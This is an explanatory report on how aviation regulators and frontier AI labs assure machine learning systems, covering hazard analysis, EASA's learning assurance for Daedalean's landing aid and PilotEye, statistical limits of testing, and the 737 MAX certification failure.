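# How safety-critical industries and frontier AI labs assure machine learning systems

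## What assurance means in certified industries and in AI labs

Assurance is the work of giving justified confidence, through argument and evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Makers of aircraft, cars and medical devices have done this for decades, and they must convince a public authority before anyone may use many of their products. Some of these products now contain machine learning components, which get their behaviour from examples instead of instructions written by a programmer. Frontier labs such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, which develop the most capable general-purpose AI models, also do assurance work, but mainly under rules they write themselves.

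People in the two fields use many of the same words with different meanings. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), who come from critical systems engineering, note in *Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* that AI researchers apply "safety" to a wide range of harms. Engineers of critical systems use the word more narrowly, for harm a system may do to its surroundings, and use "security" for harm the surroundings may do to the system.

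### The basic terms

An autopilot's altitude hold function moves the control surfaces to keep the aircraft at a height the pilot selects. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as an unwanted nose-down command from this function. Risk combines the likelihood of harm with its severity. The same unwanted command carries more risk just after take-off than at cruising height, where the crew has time to recover.

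Designers can lower the risk by adding a second altitude sensor and a monitor that disconnects the autopilot when the two readings differ. The risk left after all safeguards is called residual risk. For instance, ice could block both sensors at once and make them give the same wrong reading. Someone has to decide whether to accept that risk.

An integrity level is a grade that sets how much rigour a component needs, given how bad its failure would be. Aviation has five, called design assurance levels, from A (strictest) to E. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use in a given setting. For altitude hold, the top claim might be that the function will not put the aircraft into a dive. The claims supporting it would be that engineers found all the relevant hazards, that the requirements deal with each one, and that the software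 meets the requirements. Bloomfield and Rushby want a safety case to provide separate judgments of how safe the system is and how confident anyone can be in that assessment.

Certification is an authority's formal finding that a product meets set requirements, and the product may not enter service without it. It applies to a whole product in its setting. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies aeroplanes, engines and propellers, and considers software only as part of a specific function in a specific aeroplane. An inspector could not measure the safety of an altitude-hold function in isolation, because the hazards lie in the aircraft, the weather and the crew around it.

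### From hazard to certificate

An aircraft maker starts by listing how each function can go wrong. The FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an advisory circular describing one accepted way to meet the agency's rule for aircraft systems, calls this a functional hazard assessment. Engineers do it early and update it as the design develops. They consider what happens if a function stops or acts wrongly, so "altitude hold drops out and a warning sounds" and "altitude hold commands a dive without warning" are separate entries.

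Each entry then gets a severity class, which sets the maximum average probability of the failure per flight hour. A major failure condition significantly reduces safety margins or significantly increases the crew's workload, and its probability must be on the order of 10⁻⁵ (one in 100,000) or less. A hazardous condition greatly reduces safety margins, or seriously injures or kills a small number of people other than the flight crew, and its limit is 10⁻⁷ (one in 10 million). A catastrophic condition causes multiple deaths, usually with the loss of the aircraft, and its limit is 10⁻⁹ (one in a billion). The FAA also requires that no single failure, however improbable, lead to a catastrophic condition.

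The limit of one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic failure condition came from rough estimates. In the 1960s, while certifying Concorde, British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that a tenth of those came from the aircraft's systems. That gave a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour for all system failures together. To avoid adding up every hazard, they assumed at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions per aircraft and gave each an equal share, 10⁻⁹ per hour. The FAA still uses the figure because aircraft designed to it and the accompanying fail-safe rules have proved acceptably safe in service. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that this rate means about a 10 percent chance of one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft over 30 years. The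 paper considers the requirement not unreasonable, since an aircraft has many critical systems.

After grading the hazards, the maker writes safety requirements. Suppose one is that altitude hold must never command more than five degrees of nose-down pitch. The software team turns this into a detailed requirement for one module. A programmer writes a line of code that limits larger commands to five degrees, and a tester feeds in a false altitude reading and checks that the output stops at that limit. Rapita Systems' *DO-178C Guidance*, which covers the main standard for airborne software, describes records that link all of these items in both directions. Every requirement must lead to code and a test, and every line of code must trace back to a requirement. A line that doesn't is treated as dead code or an unapproved function. Testers also measure structural coverage, the share of the code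 that their tests have exercised. If no test reaches a line, a test or requirement is missing, or the line should not be there.

The maker then freezes the configuration, recording exactly which versions of the code, hardware and test results belong together. Without that record, the evidence might apply to a different program from the one that flies. If the maker later changes anything, it must at least work out how the change affects the existing safety assessment.

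Finally, the maker shows the evidence to the authority, which can refuse approval. The FAA advises applicants to agree on the method with the agency early. It treats a calculated probability within the limit as some evidence of compliance, but not necessarily enough.

Bloomfield and Rushby consider the beginning of this process its weak point. They report no modern aircraft accident caused by software failing to meet its requirements. The failures they know of came from flawed requirements, because engineers had missed or misjudged a hazard. Their example is the Boeing 737 MAX, whose MCAS software pushed the nose down in two fatal crashes. Boeing had not dealt with the likelihood and consequences of a fault in a single sensor.

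### Why software gets a process and no failure rate

The limits per flight hour suit parts that wear out. If each of two altitude sensors fails with a probability of 10⁻⁵ in a given hour, and they fail independently, the chance of losing both in the same hour is 10⁻¹⁰. Software failure probabilities cannot be multiplied this way. Butler and Finelli explain in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* that a program does not break or age. Its faults are present from the start, and particular inputs trigger them. Two computers running the same altitude-hold program will therefore make the same mistake at the same moment. Littlewood and Strigini note that having two teams write separate versions helps less than one would hope, because an input that is difficult for one version tends to be difficult for the other.

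Testers also cannot try every state of a complex function because, as the FAA observes, nobody can determine all the states or there are too many to test. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, which is planned, systematic work to find and correct errors in requirements, design and implementation. The rigour required depends on how severe a malfunction would be. Mobility Engineering Technology's *Ensuring the Compliance of Avionics Software with DO-178C* lists the levels, from A for software whose failure would be catastrophic to E for software with no effect on safety. A level describes the development work done, and *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) quotes the standard's warning that development to a level "does not imply the assignment of a failure rate for that software".

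Whether this is good enough has long been disputed. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) revisited their 1993 paper and restated what they took to be the standard's position: a very low failure probability is necessary, nobody can prove it, and so the authority accepts some other, insufficient method. Some had called this paraphrase a caricature. Littlewood and Strigini argued that good practice does not guarantee an ultra-reliable result, and that there was little hard evidence of how much each practice helps. Their 1993 paper includes a formula for the problem. An observer who starts out ignorant and sees a development method succeed n times out of n should expect it to succeed next time with probability (n + 1)/(n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give a probability of only 11/12.

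Daniels and Tudor disagree and hold that a failure rate for software is mostly a fiction. The accident record that Bloomfield and Rushby describe does support the process, but it comes from programs in which people could trace each line to a reason. It is not direct evidence for a component that lacks this traceability.

### What machine learning breaks

A neural network trained on recorded flights could replace the hand-written altitude hold. A neural network is a long series of simple calculations, and training adjusts the numbers in them, called weights, until the outputs fit the examples. If the trained network never commands more than five degrees of nose-down pitch, that behavior results from all its weights together. No line of code implements the requirement, and an inspector will not find the limit by reading the weights.

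Test coverage also reveals little about a neural network. In *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification*, Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer, engineers at Leonardo, Airbus Helicopters and Collins Aerospace, explain that every input exercises all the neurons to some degree, so a single test can reach 100 percent coverage and show almost nothing. They add that developers train a network on powerful computers and then move it to a small one on board, where its behaviour can differ slightly. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems* (2021) reviewed how well existing aerospace standards fit machine learning and, in Bezzecchi and colleagues' summary, found that traditional methods do not give enough confidence on their own. In response, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) introduced learning assurance, a set of planned and checked steps that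 give confidence in a trained model and its data. EASA's *Concept Paper* lists challenges that include determining whether the data represent real use and showing the absence of unintended behaviour.

Much of the usual assurance process still applies, though. Altitude hold still has a stated purpose, a known aircraft around it, a list of hazards and a severity class for each. Engineers can also put a guard behind the network, a few lines of ordinary code that limit any command to five degrees, and they can trace and test those lines in the usual way. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards where checking an answer is simpler than producing it. In their eight-step outline of safety engineering, machine learning in itself makes it difficult only to specify how a system works and to verify against that specification.

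### How a frontier lab reaches a release

General-purpose models also lack the earlier steps. A lab begins by training the model, adjusting its weights so that it predicts what comes next in an enormous body of text and other data. The lab then trains it further to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Staff find out what the model can do largely afterwards, by running evaluations. These test a model's capabilities and tendencies, for example whether it can break into a computer network or guide a novice through making a biological weapon.

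The staff compare the results with the capability thresholds in the lab's safety framework, its published policy on severe risks. A capability threshold is a level of dangerous ability at which the framework calls for stated safeguards, such as training the model to refuse certain requests, monitoring its use, and limiting who has access. The lab's own leaders then decide whether to release the model, and the lab publishes a report called a system card, which describes the model, the evaluations and the safeguards.

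Labs work in this order because of the kind of product they build. Nobody at the lab wrote a requirement for altitude hold, but an engineer may ask the finished model to write an altitude-hold function, a student may ask it to explain one, and a saboteur may ask how to confuse the sensors that the function relies on. The model is trained only to predict well across everything in its data, and very many abilities help with that. Developers can forecast a larger model's average prediction error fairly well from smaller models, but they can't use that average to list the tasks the model will be able to do.

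Researchers call an ability emergent when it is absent or negligible in smaller models and appears in larger ones without anyone having specifically aimed for it. Such abilities can seem to appear suddenly partly because of how tests are scored. Suppose a task requires ten correct symbols in a row, and errors are independent. A model that gets each symbol right 60 percent of the time solves the task in 0.6 percent of attempts. At 80 percent per symbol it solves 11 percent, and at 95 percent it solves 60 percent. Steady improvement in per-symbol accuracy therefore looks like a jump in the test score. Either way, an assessor who does not know which tasks to track cannot list the emergent abilities in advance. New tools or better prompts can also draw out abilities after release, so an evaluation that fails to find an ability is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

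Bloomfield and Rushby grant that the traditional approach is hard to apply here, since the developer does not know the application, its surroundings or the other components that might catch an error. They still criticize what labs had put in its place by late 2024. The frameworks they examined relied on weak forms of assurance such as red-teaming, in which testers play the attacker, and on adjusting the model itself, which they liken to a fox guarding the henhouse. They also object that the commitments companies made at the Seoul AI summit of May 2024 concentrate on worst cases without explaining how they were chosen. They propose selecting some representative applications and putting each through the full process, starting with hazard analysis.

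### How much testing can show

With no code to trace, both the maker of the neural altitude hold and the frontier lab lean on tests, and there is a simple limit to what tests can prove. Suppose testers run n trials, each independent of the others and each representative of real use, and see no failure. If the true chance of failure per trial is p, the chance of such a clean run is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which a clean run would happen only 5 percent of the time:

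(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n.

The same rule holds for a constant failure rate per hour, with n as the number of failure-free hours. Applied to aviation's limits, it gives these figures:

| Failure condition | Limit per flight hour | Failure-free hours needed | One unit running day and night |
|---|---|---|---|
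| Major | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years |
| Hazardous | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years |
| Catastrophic | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years |

Daniels and Tudor reproduce a table from IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronic systems. The table gives the same figure of 3 billion hours, and 4.6 billion hours for 99 percent confidence.

Littlewood and Strigini used Bayesian statistics, which combines test results with what an observer believed beforehand. For an observer with no prior knowledge, a system that has run t hours without failure has an even chance of running another t hours, so an even chance of surviving a billion hours takes a billion hours of failure-free testing. Prior belief can shorten the test, but the conclusion then depends almost entirely on that belief. Someone who tests for a thousand hours and wants to conclude that the system has an even chance of surviving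 a million must more or less believe that before testing. In the same year, Butler and Finelli, at NASA, calculated how long it would take to see one failure in a system with a 10⁻⁹ chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. It would take 1.14 million years with one copy on test, and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

Repairing faults as they appear does not make the method work. Butler and Finelli fitted a standard model of improving reliability to data from an experimental program, and the model predicted that it would take about 340,000 years of testing to expose the last fault keeping the program from the target. Strictly, every repair also resets the count of failure-free hours, because those hours were run on the old version. The same is true when a lab finds a harmful answer and retrains the model.

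Daniels and Tudor think even the 3/n bound is too generous, because software rarely meets its assumptions. They imagine a program with a counter that overflows at 65,536. After 65,535 correct runs, the formula gives an upper bound of about 1 in 22,000 on the probability of failure, but the next run is certain to fail. A program that mishandles 29 February can run for 35,000 hours without failing between one leap day and the next.

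Language models are easier to test extensively because a prompt costs far less than a flight hour. A lab can send 300,000 prompts and, if none produces a failure, claim an upper bound of 10⁻⁵ on the failure rate per prompt. Littlewood and Strigini saw a similar shift by 2011, when cheap computing had made very long simulated tests feasible for some software and doubt had moved to the test set-up and the means of judging whether an output is correct. Large-scale use offsets part of the benefit of more testing, because at 10⁻⁵ per prompt, a service that answers a billion prompts could still produce 10,000 failures.

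### When an adversary chooses the inputs

The 3/n bound assumes that the test prompts are representative of those the model will receive, but attackers deliberately look for unusual ones. A strange phrase that defeats a model's refusal training might turn up once in a trillion ordinary prompts, so random testing would almost never find it. An attacker who finds it can use it every time, which makes the failure rate for that attacker close to one. Attackers' attempts are also not independent, since they learn from each refusal and share what works. The bound still holds for the kind of prompts the lab sampled, but it does not limit what a determined person can get out of the model.

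Red-teaming deals with attackers more directly, but a clean result shows only that these testers did not succeed in the time they had, and no formula converts that result into a failure rate. The nuclear industry deals with attackers by defining a design basis threat, a worst case that a plant must withstand. Bloomfield and Rushby would like to see this idea applied to AI, but they doubt that anyone can easily list enough such cases.

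Aviation keeps deliberate attacks out of its failure-rate calculations. The FAA's definition of the external events that a safety assessment must consider includes gusts, lightning and bird strikes but excludes sabotage, and separate industry standards cover the security of airborne systems. The included events don't target an autopilot's weak points as an attacker would. A frontier lab can't separate safety from security in this way, because deliberate misuse is one of the main hazards its safety framework is meant to control.

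## Aviation: approving a neural network for the cockpit

Pilots landing at a large airport can follow an instrument landing system, whose radio beams show how far the aircraft is from the runway's centre line and from the correct descent path. Many small airfields have no such equipment. Daedalean, a Swiss company founded in 2016, built a system that produces similar guidance from a camera on the aircraft's nose, using a neural network to locate the runway in each picture. The European regulator, EASA, worked through this system as an example in Issue 02 of its Concept Paper, published in March 2024. The paper lists objectives that EASA expects applicants to meet and can apply to individual projects until formal rules exist.

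### What the landing system does

The developer first states the intended function and conditions of use, as with any aircraft equipment. Daedalean's system is for general aviation aircraft landing on hard-surface runways, in daylight and in weather clear enough to fly by sight. It tracks the runways in the camera's view, and the pilot selects one or uses the one in the flight plan. During the final descent, the system calculates the aircraft's position relative to that runway and its deviation from the glide slope, the planned descent path. Each output comes with an estimate of its uncertainty and a flag showing whether it is valid.

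Developers define the conditions of use as measurable parameters. For the whole system, these are altitude, glide slope, lateral deviation, distance to the runway, time of day and weather. The network's operational design domain, the stated conditions for which its developers assure it, adds the brightness and contrast of the image. The network takes colour images of 512 by 512 pixels from one specific camera over a given region of the world. Fitting a different camera could therefore take the network outside its domain, even on the same runway in the same weather.

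The neural network does only two jobs. It finds the runway in the full image, then works out the runway's geometry from a cropped image. Ordinary software prepares the images, turns the geometry into a position, smooths the result over time, checks the sensors and decides whether to show the guidance. Developers can trace and test all of this software by the usual methods.

EASA also classifies AI systems by how much authority they have, on a scale separate from the design assurance levels A to E. At Level 1, a person makes every decision and takes every action. A 1A system supplies information, and a 1B system also helps the person choose what to do. At Level 2, the system can select and carry out actions while a person oversees it and can override it. A Level 3 system has full authority, and a person either monitors it from a distance or is not involved at all. Daedalean's system is Level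 1A because it only displays information to the pilot, who flies the aircraft. Connecting it to an autopilot would probably move it to Level 2 or higher.

### Hazards and the assurance level

If the guidance disappears, the pilot can land by eye or climb away and try again. Guidance that is wrong but looks right is more dangerous, because the pilot may follow it towards the ground short of the runway. EASA considers that the system could contribute to failure conditions as severe as "hazardous", the second most severe class, and expects more severe ones if the system were linked to an autopilot.

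The example does not give the network an assurance level. In the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, the five levels correspond to the five severity classes, which would put a hazardous failure at level B. The required level can be lower for small aircraft. The FAA suggests, for instance, that level D may be enough for a system that could cause loss of control of a small drone. A landing aid for light aircraft might therefore need only level C, which matters because EASA does not yet accept learned components at level B. Designers of conventional systems can sometimes lower a component's level by backing it up with an independent one, but EASA does not allow such reductions for items inside a learned component.

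### The W-shaped process

Engineers usually draw aircraft development as a V. Requirements run down the left side, from the aircraft to the system to the individual item, and tests run up the right side. Training a neural network breaks traceability near the bottom of the left side, because nobody can link the network's weights to the requirements above them.

EASA and Daedalean took up this problem in a joint project from July 2019 to March 2020. EASA calls the resulting report a first major step in defining learning assurance. Issue 02 requires learning assurance to show that developers have found and corrected the errors in the learning, and that the finished component meets its requirements at a stated level of performance. The component must also be robust and generalise well enough to data it was not trained on.

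The project also produced a W-shaped development cycle. The first V of the W covers the data and the training, and the second covers the move to the aircraft's computer. *Concepts of Design Assurance for Neural Networks (CoDANN) II* (Cima, Cluzeau and colleagues, 2024), the report of a second joint project, describes the cycle's steps.

Like the V, the cycle starts with requirements. In the landing example, Daedalean and the regulators did not write complete requirements for the system or its parts, although EASA says these would be central to a real assessment. This gap matters because Bloomfield and Rushby trace software-related accidents to flawed requirements.

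In the next stage, data management, several people working independently mark the four corners of the runway in every image. Reviewers check samples of the labels under ISO 2859-1, a standard for inspecting goods in batches. The developers then split the images into a training set for adjusting the weights, a validation set for comparing versions of the network, and a test set for the final check. They split by runway and by landing because a test containing only familiar runways would not reveal whether the network had merely memorised them. A separate group makes the test set, which the developers cannot access and which has no labels until the test begins.

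Before training, the team chooses the type of network, the measures of success and the software it will use. Runway detection is measured by precision, the share of detections that are real runways, and recall, the share of real runways that the network detects. The box drawn around the runway is measured by the Jaccard distance, which is calculated by dividing the area that the predicted and true boxes share by the total area they cover, then subtracting the result from one. A perfect match scores zero. The team then trains the network several times on different subsets of the data. If the results change a lot, the network depends too heavily on a few images.

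Engineers next run the trained network on the test set. They study its failures and make saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that most influenced an output. Such a map could show that the network relies on nearby buildings to find one runway. Engineers also measure how far an error in the network's output shifts the aircraft's calculated position.

The second V begins when engineers convert the network to run on the aircraft's computer. The conversion can change the network's outputs slightly, so they verify its accuracy again on that computer, along with its running time and memory use. In EASA's example, the evidence comes mainly from tests of the installed network and relies little on trust in the training software and hardware. Daedalean had not reached this stage, and for lack of time, the flight tests behind a 2022 FAA report used uncertified commercial hardware.

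Near the end, independent reviewers check that the team used the data properly throughout and that the data match the requirements. Engineers then verify the whole system against its requirements, as in any other aircraft project.

### What a test set can guarantee

EASA wants applicants to give "quantifiable generalisation bounds", numerical limits on how much worse a network may perform in service than in development. Suppose the network counts as wrong on an image if it places any runway corner too far from its true position. Its in-sample error is the share of training images on which it is wrong. Its out-of-sample error is the probability that it will be wrong on a new image taken under the conditions of use. The difference between the two is the generalisation gap. A network that only memorised its training images would have an in-sample error of zero and an out-of-sample error close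 to one.

Nobody can measure the out-of-sample error directly, because it is an average over every picture the camera might take. Engineers estimate it from the test set, and an inequality that the statistician Wassily Hoeffding published in 1963 limits how far off the estimate can be. If the n test images are independent draws from the conditions of use, then

P(|E_test − E_out| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2nε²)

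where E_test is the error on the test set, E_out is the out-of-sample error and ε is the margin. For 95 percent confidence, set the right side to 0.05 and solve for the margin:

ε = √(ln 40 / 2n) ≈ √(1.84 / n)

With 100,000 images the margin is 0.0043, or 0.43 percentage points, so a network that is wrong on 1 percent of the test images could have a true error rate as high as 1.43 percent. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, and a margin of 10⁻⁵ takes about 18 billion.

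That number is so large partly because Hoeffding's inequality is general. It holds for any error measure between 0 and 1, including the Jaccard distance, and doesn't use the fact that errors may be rare. For a right-or-wrong measure and a test with no errors, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 10⁻⁵ after 300,000 images. However, a perception network is unlikely to get through 300,000 varied images without an error.

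The inequality also assumes that the developers fixed the network before they saw the test results. If they try M networks on the same test set and keep the best, they must multiply the right side by M. With 1,000 candidates and 100,000 images, the margin grows from 0.43 to 0.73 percentage points. Cima and colleagues warn that evaluating several models on the test set may invalidate the guarantee unless teams control it carefully.

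The same reasoning explains why the in-sample error is such a poor guide to the error on new data. Training in effect chooses among all possible settings of the weights. A network with a million 32-bit weights has 2 to the power of 32 million settings. Using that number for M, with 100,000 training images, gives a margin of more than 10, which is useless for an error that cannot exceed 1. Tighter "complexity-based" bounds take account of how flexible a network really is. EASA's example combines this approach with an "evaluation-based" one that relies on held-out data.

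Even a valid bound limits only the average error. If 1 percent of approaches are to wet runways in low sun, the network could fail on every one of them and still have an overall error of 1 percent. Engineers must also check how well the data cover each combination of the listed conditions, and how the network performs in each.

### Why video frames are not independent

A camera produces 100,000 images quickly. At 30 images a second, for example, a three-minute approach yields 5,400 pictures of the same runway, in the same light, through the same dirt on the lens. If the network misreads one of them, it will probably misread the next one too.

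At that rate, 100,000 pictures come from about 19 approaches. The cautious method is to count approaches instead of pictures. The average error over each approach is a number between 0 and 1, so Hoeffding's inequality still applies, but with n = 19 the margin rises from 0.43 to 31 percentage points. A common, less severe approximation divides the number of images by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of frames per approach and ρ is the correlation between their errors. With a correlation of only 0.1, the 100,000 pictures are equivalent to about 185 independent ones, and the margin is about 10 points. Approaches to the same runway are also not fully independent, which is another reason to split the data by runway.

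Correlation between errors also matters in flight. Ordinary software smooths the network's outputs over time, so an error in a single frame does little harm. But smoothing cannot remove an error that persists, for example if the network mistakes a taxiway for the runway in every frame. Daedalean's test requirements therefore cover how errors are distributed over sequences of frames. EASA's example relies on the smoothing software to stop the probability of error from building up over time.

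### Inputs outside the domain

Every bound of this kind applies only to inputs like those in the data. A network trained on pictures from clear days will still produce four corners for a picture of fog, and they may look plausible. Daedalean's system therefore includes a monitor for out-of-distribution inputs, meaning pictures unlike those the developers planned for.

The example uses a technique called ODIN to build a discriminator, a function that separates familiar images from unfamiliar ones. ODIN makes a small, calculated change to the image and rescales the network's confidence scores. Familiar images then tend to score higher than unfamiliar ones, so engineers can set a threshold between them. When the monitor detects an unfamiliar image, or the estimated uncertainty is high, the system switches off its guidance. The pilot's display also shows a close-up of the runway with the detected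 corners marked, so the pilot can see if one is misplaced.

If the monitor misses unfamiliar images, the pilot gets guidance that no test supports, and if it rejects too many good ones, the system is of little use. Such a monitor is much easier to build for a landing aid than for a general-purpose model, because Daedalean can specify what a normal input looks like. The landing aid can also switch off safely, since the pilot can see the runway. A system that had to land an aircraft by itself in fog would need a backup that could take over.

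### Which learned components EASA accepts

Issue 02 initially excludes learned airborne items at levels A and B. EASA explains that there is little operational experience with its guidance and that the agency does not yet have accepted ways to show compliance with some of the hardest objectives at the highest levels. For unsupervised learning, in which the training data carry no labels, EASA initially allows only level D, because methods such as generalisation bounds are even less mature for it. EASA intends to revisit the limits as experience grows.

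A better process alone would probably not be enough to lift the exclusion. Testing would have to make up for the missing traceability, and by the arithmetic above, a test set cannot demonstrate failure rates as low as the limits for hazardous and catastrophic failures.

EASA has since begun turning the paper into rules. *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, the terms of reference, makes Issue 02 the basis. The first result was Notice of Proposed Amendment (NPA) 2025-07 of November 2025, which EASA presents as detailed specifications in response to the EU's AI Act. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, EASA says that the proposal initially limits how critical an AI system may be. EASA does not name the levels there, but the cut-off most likely stays below level B because the proposal grew out of Issue 02. The proposal also forbids learning during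 operation, so developers would train offline and introduce updates through a documented change process.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, thinks this is the least that regulators should ask. It told Halldale that "black box" systems, whose decision-making people cannot understand, are unsuitable for such uses, and that labelling a system AI should not excuse a lower level of control. Read strictly, that position would rule out Daedalean's network at any level, because saliency maps and a marked-up display show what the network found but don't explain how all its weights produced the answer.

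EASA (2026) opened a consultation on Proposed Issue 03 of the Concept Paper in June, with comments due by 12 August. The draft adds reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards, as well as symbolic AI and Level 3 systems. The announcement does not mention the exclusion of levels A and B. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), a blog post on the opening chapters, reports that EASA would let a system that demonstrably makes flying safer overall drop one assurance level. The reduction would never apply to the most catastrophic failure conditions or go below a set floor, and a dedicated EASA board would decide. Certification has traditionally considered only the harm a failure can do, so giving credit for accidents prevented would be a real change.

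This framework has expanded to include language models. Issue 02 mentions them but applies only to narrower machine learning. In November 2025, Waller's slide presentation for the agency, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, listed them as an example of hybrid AI, which combines learning with explicit logic or knowledge. NPA 2025-07 covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning, hybrid AI and generative AI for later, according to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*. Proposed Issue 03 includes language models, according to the blog summary, and would allow off-the-shelf ones under strict limits on criticality. EASA would still consider only systems built for specific jobs, and it says artificial general intelligence cannot currently be certified.

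An airline's supplier might also use a language model as an engineering tool, to write code or test cases, without installing the model on the aircraft. Aviation already has a procedure, called qualification, for showing that a tool is reliable enough for the work that depends on it. EASA (2026) applies the same principle to AI in a paper for a September conference of aviation directors. A tool may not need qualification if engineers fully and independently verify its output. Otherwise, they should qualify it to a level that matches the risk.

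A language model that drafts code for the altitude-hold function can thus stay unqualified, as long as people verify the code in full. A model that replaces the reviewer would need to be qualified. The FAA also holds companies responsible for their products and their evidence of compliance, regardless of what produced the documents. Drafting code for people to verify is probably the easiest way to bring language models into aviation, since the evidence concerns the finished code and nobody has to show that the model's behaviour stays within limits. It saves less time, though, if checking the code takes as long as writing it.

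### The joint standard and learned versus learning AI

Regulators usually leave the technical detail to industry standards. Since 2019, SAE International and EUROCAE, a European aviation standards body, have been developing a joint standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. According to their presentation on the seventh draft, *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), the first issue is limited to supervised learning and to networks that do not change in service. It excludes components above level C, information security and human factors.

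The presentation says that a deployed model is software, and is either correct and qualified or incorrect and not qualified. It also says that safety in machine learning means performing at set thresholds, with some errors accepted. These ideas are hard to reconcile. A network that misplaces the runway in 1 percent of pictures is "correct" only if the word means that it meets its threshold, and the word has a different meaning when applied to the five-degree limit in altitude hold.

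Progress has been slow. The first SAE ballot, which closed in April 2025, drew about 1,800 comments. The committee then planned to publish in June 2026, but EUROCAE's web page for the working group, *WG-114*, lists ED-324 as a draft with a target date of 31 December 2026. A separate report on reinforcement learning is due in mid-2027.

The ban on changes in service follows the FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI. Developers train a learned system offline and then freeze it, so the authority can assess the version that will fly. If they retrain it on data from service, the new version must go through safety assurance again. A learning system keeps changing in operation, so nobody can approve each version in advance. Assurance would have to cover the learning itself, which the FAA regards as a research topic. The FAA notes that such a system could adapt in ways that make it less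 safe than the approved version.

A frozen network can still be hard to analyse. The FAA says engineers may be unable to identify how a network can misbehave, which undermines the standard method of listing each failure and its effects. The agency has not settled on one kind of evidence for all applications. It prefers to gain experience with low-risk applications, and writes issue papers for individual projects.

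### PilotEye

The project furthest along this route is PilotEye, a traffic detector that Daedalean developed with Avidyne, an American maker of cockpit electronics. Existing traffic displays depend largely on signals from the other aircraft, but birds and some gliders send none. PilotEye searches camera images for them and alerts the pilot. Like the landing aid, it leaves the pilot to act. Cima and colleagues used visual traffic detection as the main example in the second joint project, so EASA had studied the function before it had to assess a product.

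The application for approval dates from December 2021, and the FAA and EASA have worked on it at the same time. The system is to be certified to level C, according to AIN's 2025 article *Situational Intelligence Empowering Pilots, Enabling Uncrewed Flight*, which relies heavily on the company's account. Delegations from both regulators made several week-long visits to Daedalean's offices. Aviation authorities audit airborne software in four stages, covering the plans, development, verification and final evidence. PilotEye had passed two of them by mid-2025, and *Daedalean PilotEye*, in the magazine of the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), gives that summer as the start of the third.

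The expected dates have passed. *EASA Gears Up For First Level 1 AI Certification Next Year* (Dubois, 2024) quotes the head of EASA's AI programme as saying the framework would allow a first Level 1 certification in 2025. AIN gave the end of 2025 for PilotEye. EASA's September 2026 conference paper still describes assistance to aircrew as something industry is exploring and mentions no certified product.

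In August 2025 Destinus, a Dutch maker of unmanned aircraft, announced that it would buy Daedalean and use the technology in its own civil and military systems. The deal adds to the uncertainty because it gives Daedalean a market besides private pilots, and perhaps less reason to hurry the civil certificate.

PilotEye has gone nearly five years since application without a known certificate, a long time for a system that only advises the pilot. Some of the delay comes from being first, since the company's chief executive, Bas Gouverneur, told AOPA that nobody had tried the new concepts in practice before this project. The regulators did not have to refuse PilotEye to keep it out of service, because the company must produce the missing evidence before it can get a certificate.

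### Independence and the Boeing 737 MAX

All of this depends on an authority that can judge the evidence for itself. The 737 MAX shows that an authority can have legal power without exercising independent judgement. US law lets the FAA delegate certification work to manufacturers, whose employees check compliance on the agency's behalf. Boeing employees did much of this work on the 737 MAX, including on the safety assessment that covered MCAS, the software involved in both crashes.

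Boeing first designed MCAS to act in high-speed manoeuvres and to move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. It later extended the function to low speeds and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees. American investigators found that key FAA staff did not know the full extent of the change. The agency could have refused approval at any point, but its staff lacked the information that would have given them a reason to. The two 737 MAX crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Congress tightened the rules on delegation in 2020, and EASA carried out its own review before allowing the aircraft to return to service in Europe.

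Some delegation is hard to avoid because the people who know a design best work for its maker. Neural networks make regulators more dependent on the company. Inspectors can read the code of a conventional program, but they can't investigate doubts about Daedalean's network without the company's images, labels, training records and test set. The separate groups that prepare the training and test data also work for the applicant. The FAA has hired a chief adviser on machine learning and several certification specialists with AI experience, but this is a small staff, and the companies hold most of the expertise in the field.

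The European method has a similar weakness, because Daedalean helped EASA write the W-shaped process and was then among the first to seek approval under it. This is much less serious than what happened at Boeing, since EASA and the FAA have kept the decision and each can see how the other judges the evidence. Foreign authorities relied heavily on the FAA's findings when they first approved the 737 MAX, whereas EASA and the FAA are examining the same evidence on PilotEye before either has approved it.

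MCAS also became dangerous because of a change made late in development, and even a small round of retraining can alter every weight in a neural network. EASA lists the rule for classifying design changes as major or minor among the rules that may need new guidance for AI. Until that guidance exists, a manufacturer and its regulator have to decide case by case how much of the evidence to produce again for a retrained network.

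## Driverless cars: safety cases, road miles and regulators

Waymo, the driverless taxi company owned by Google's parent Alphabet, largely decides for itself how much evidence a new version of its software needs. Its cars use machine learning to recognise what is around them and predict what other road users will do. Like an aircraft maker, Waymo lists hazards, limits the conditions in which its cars may operate and writes a safety case. But it sets its own targets and its own leaders approve each release, as happens at frontier labs.

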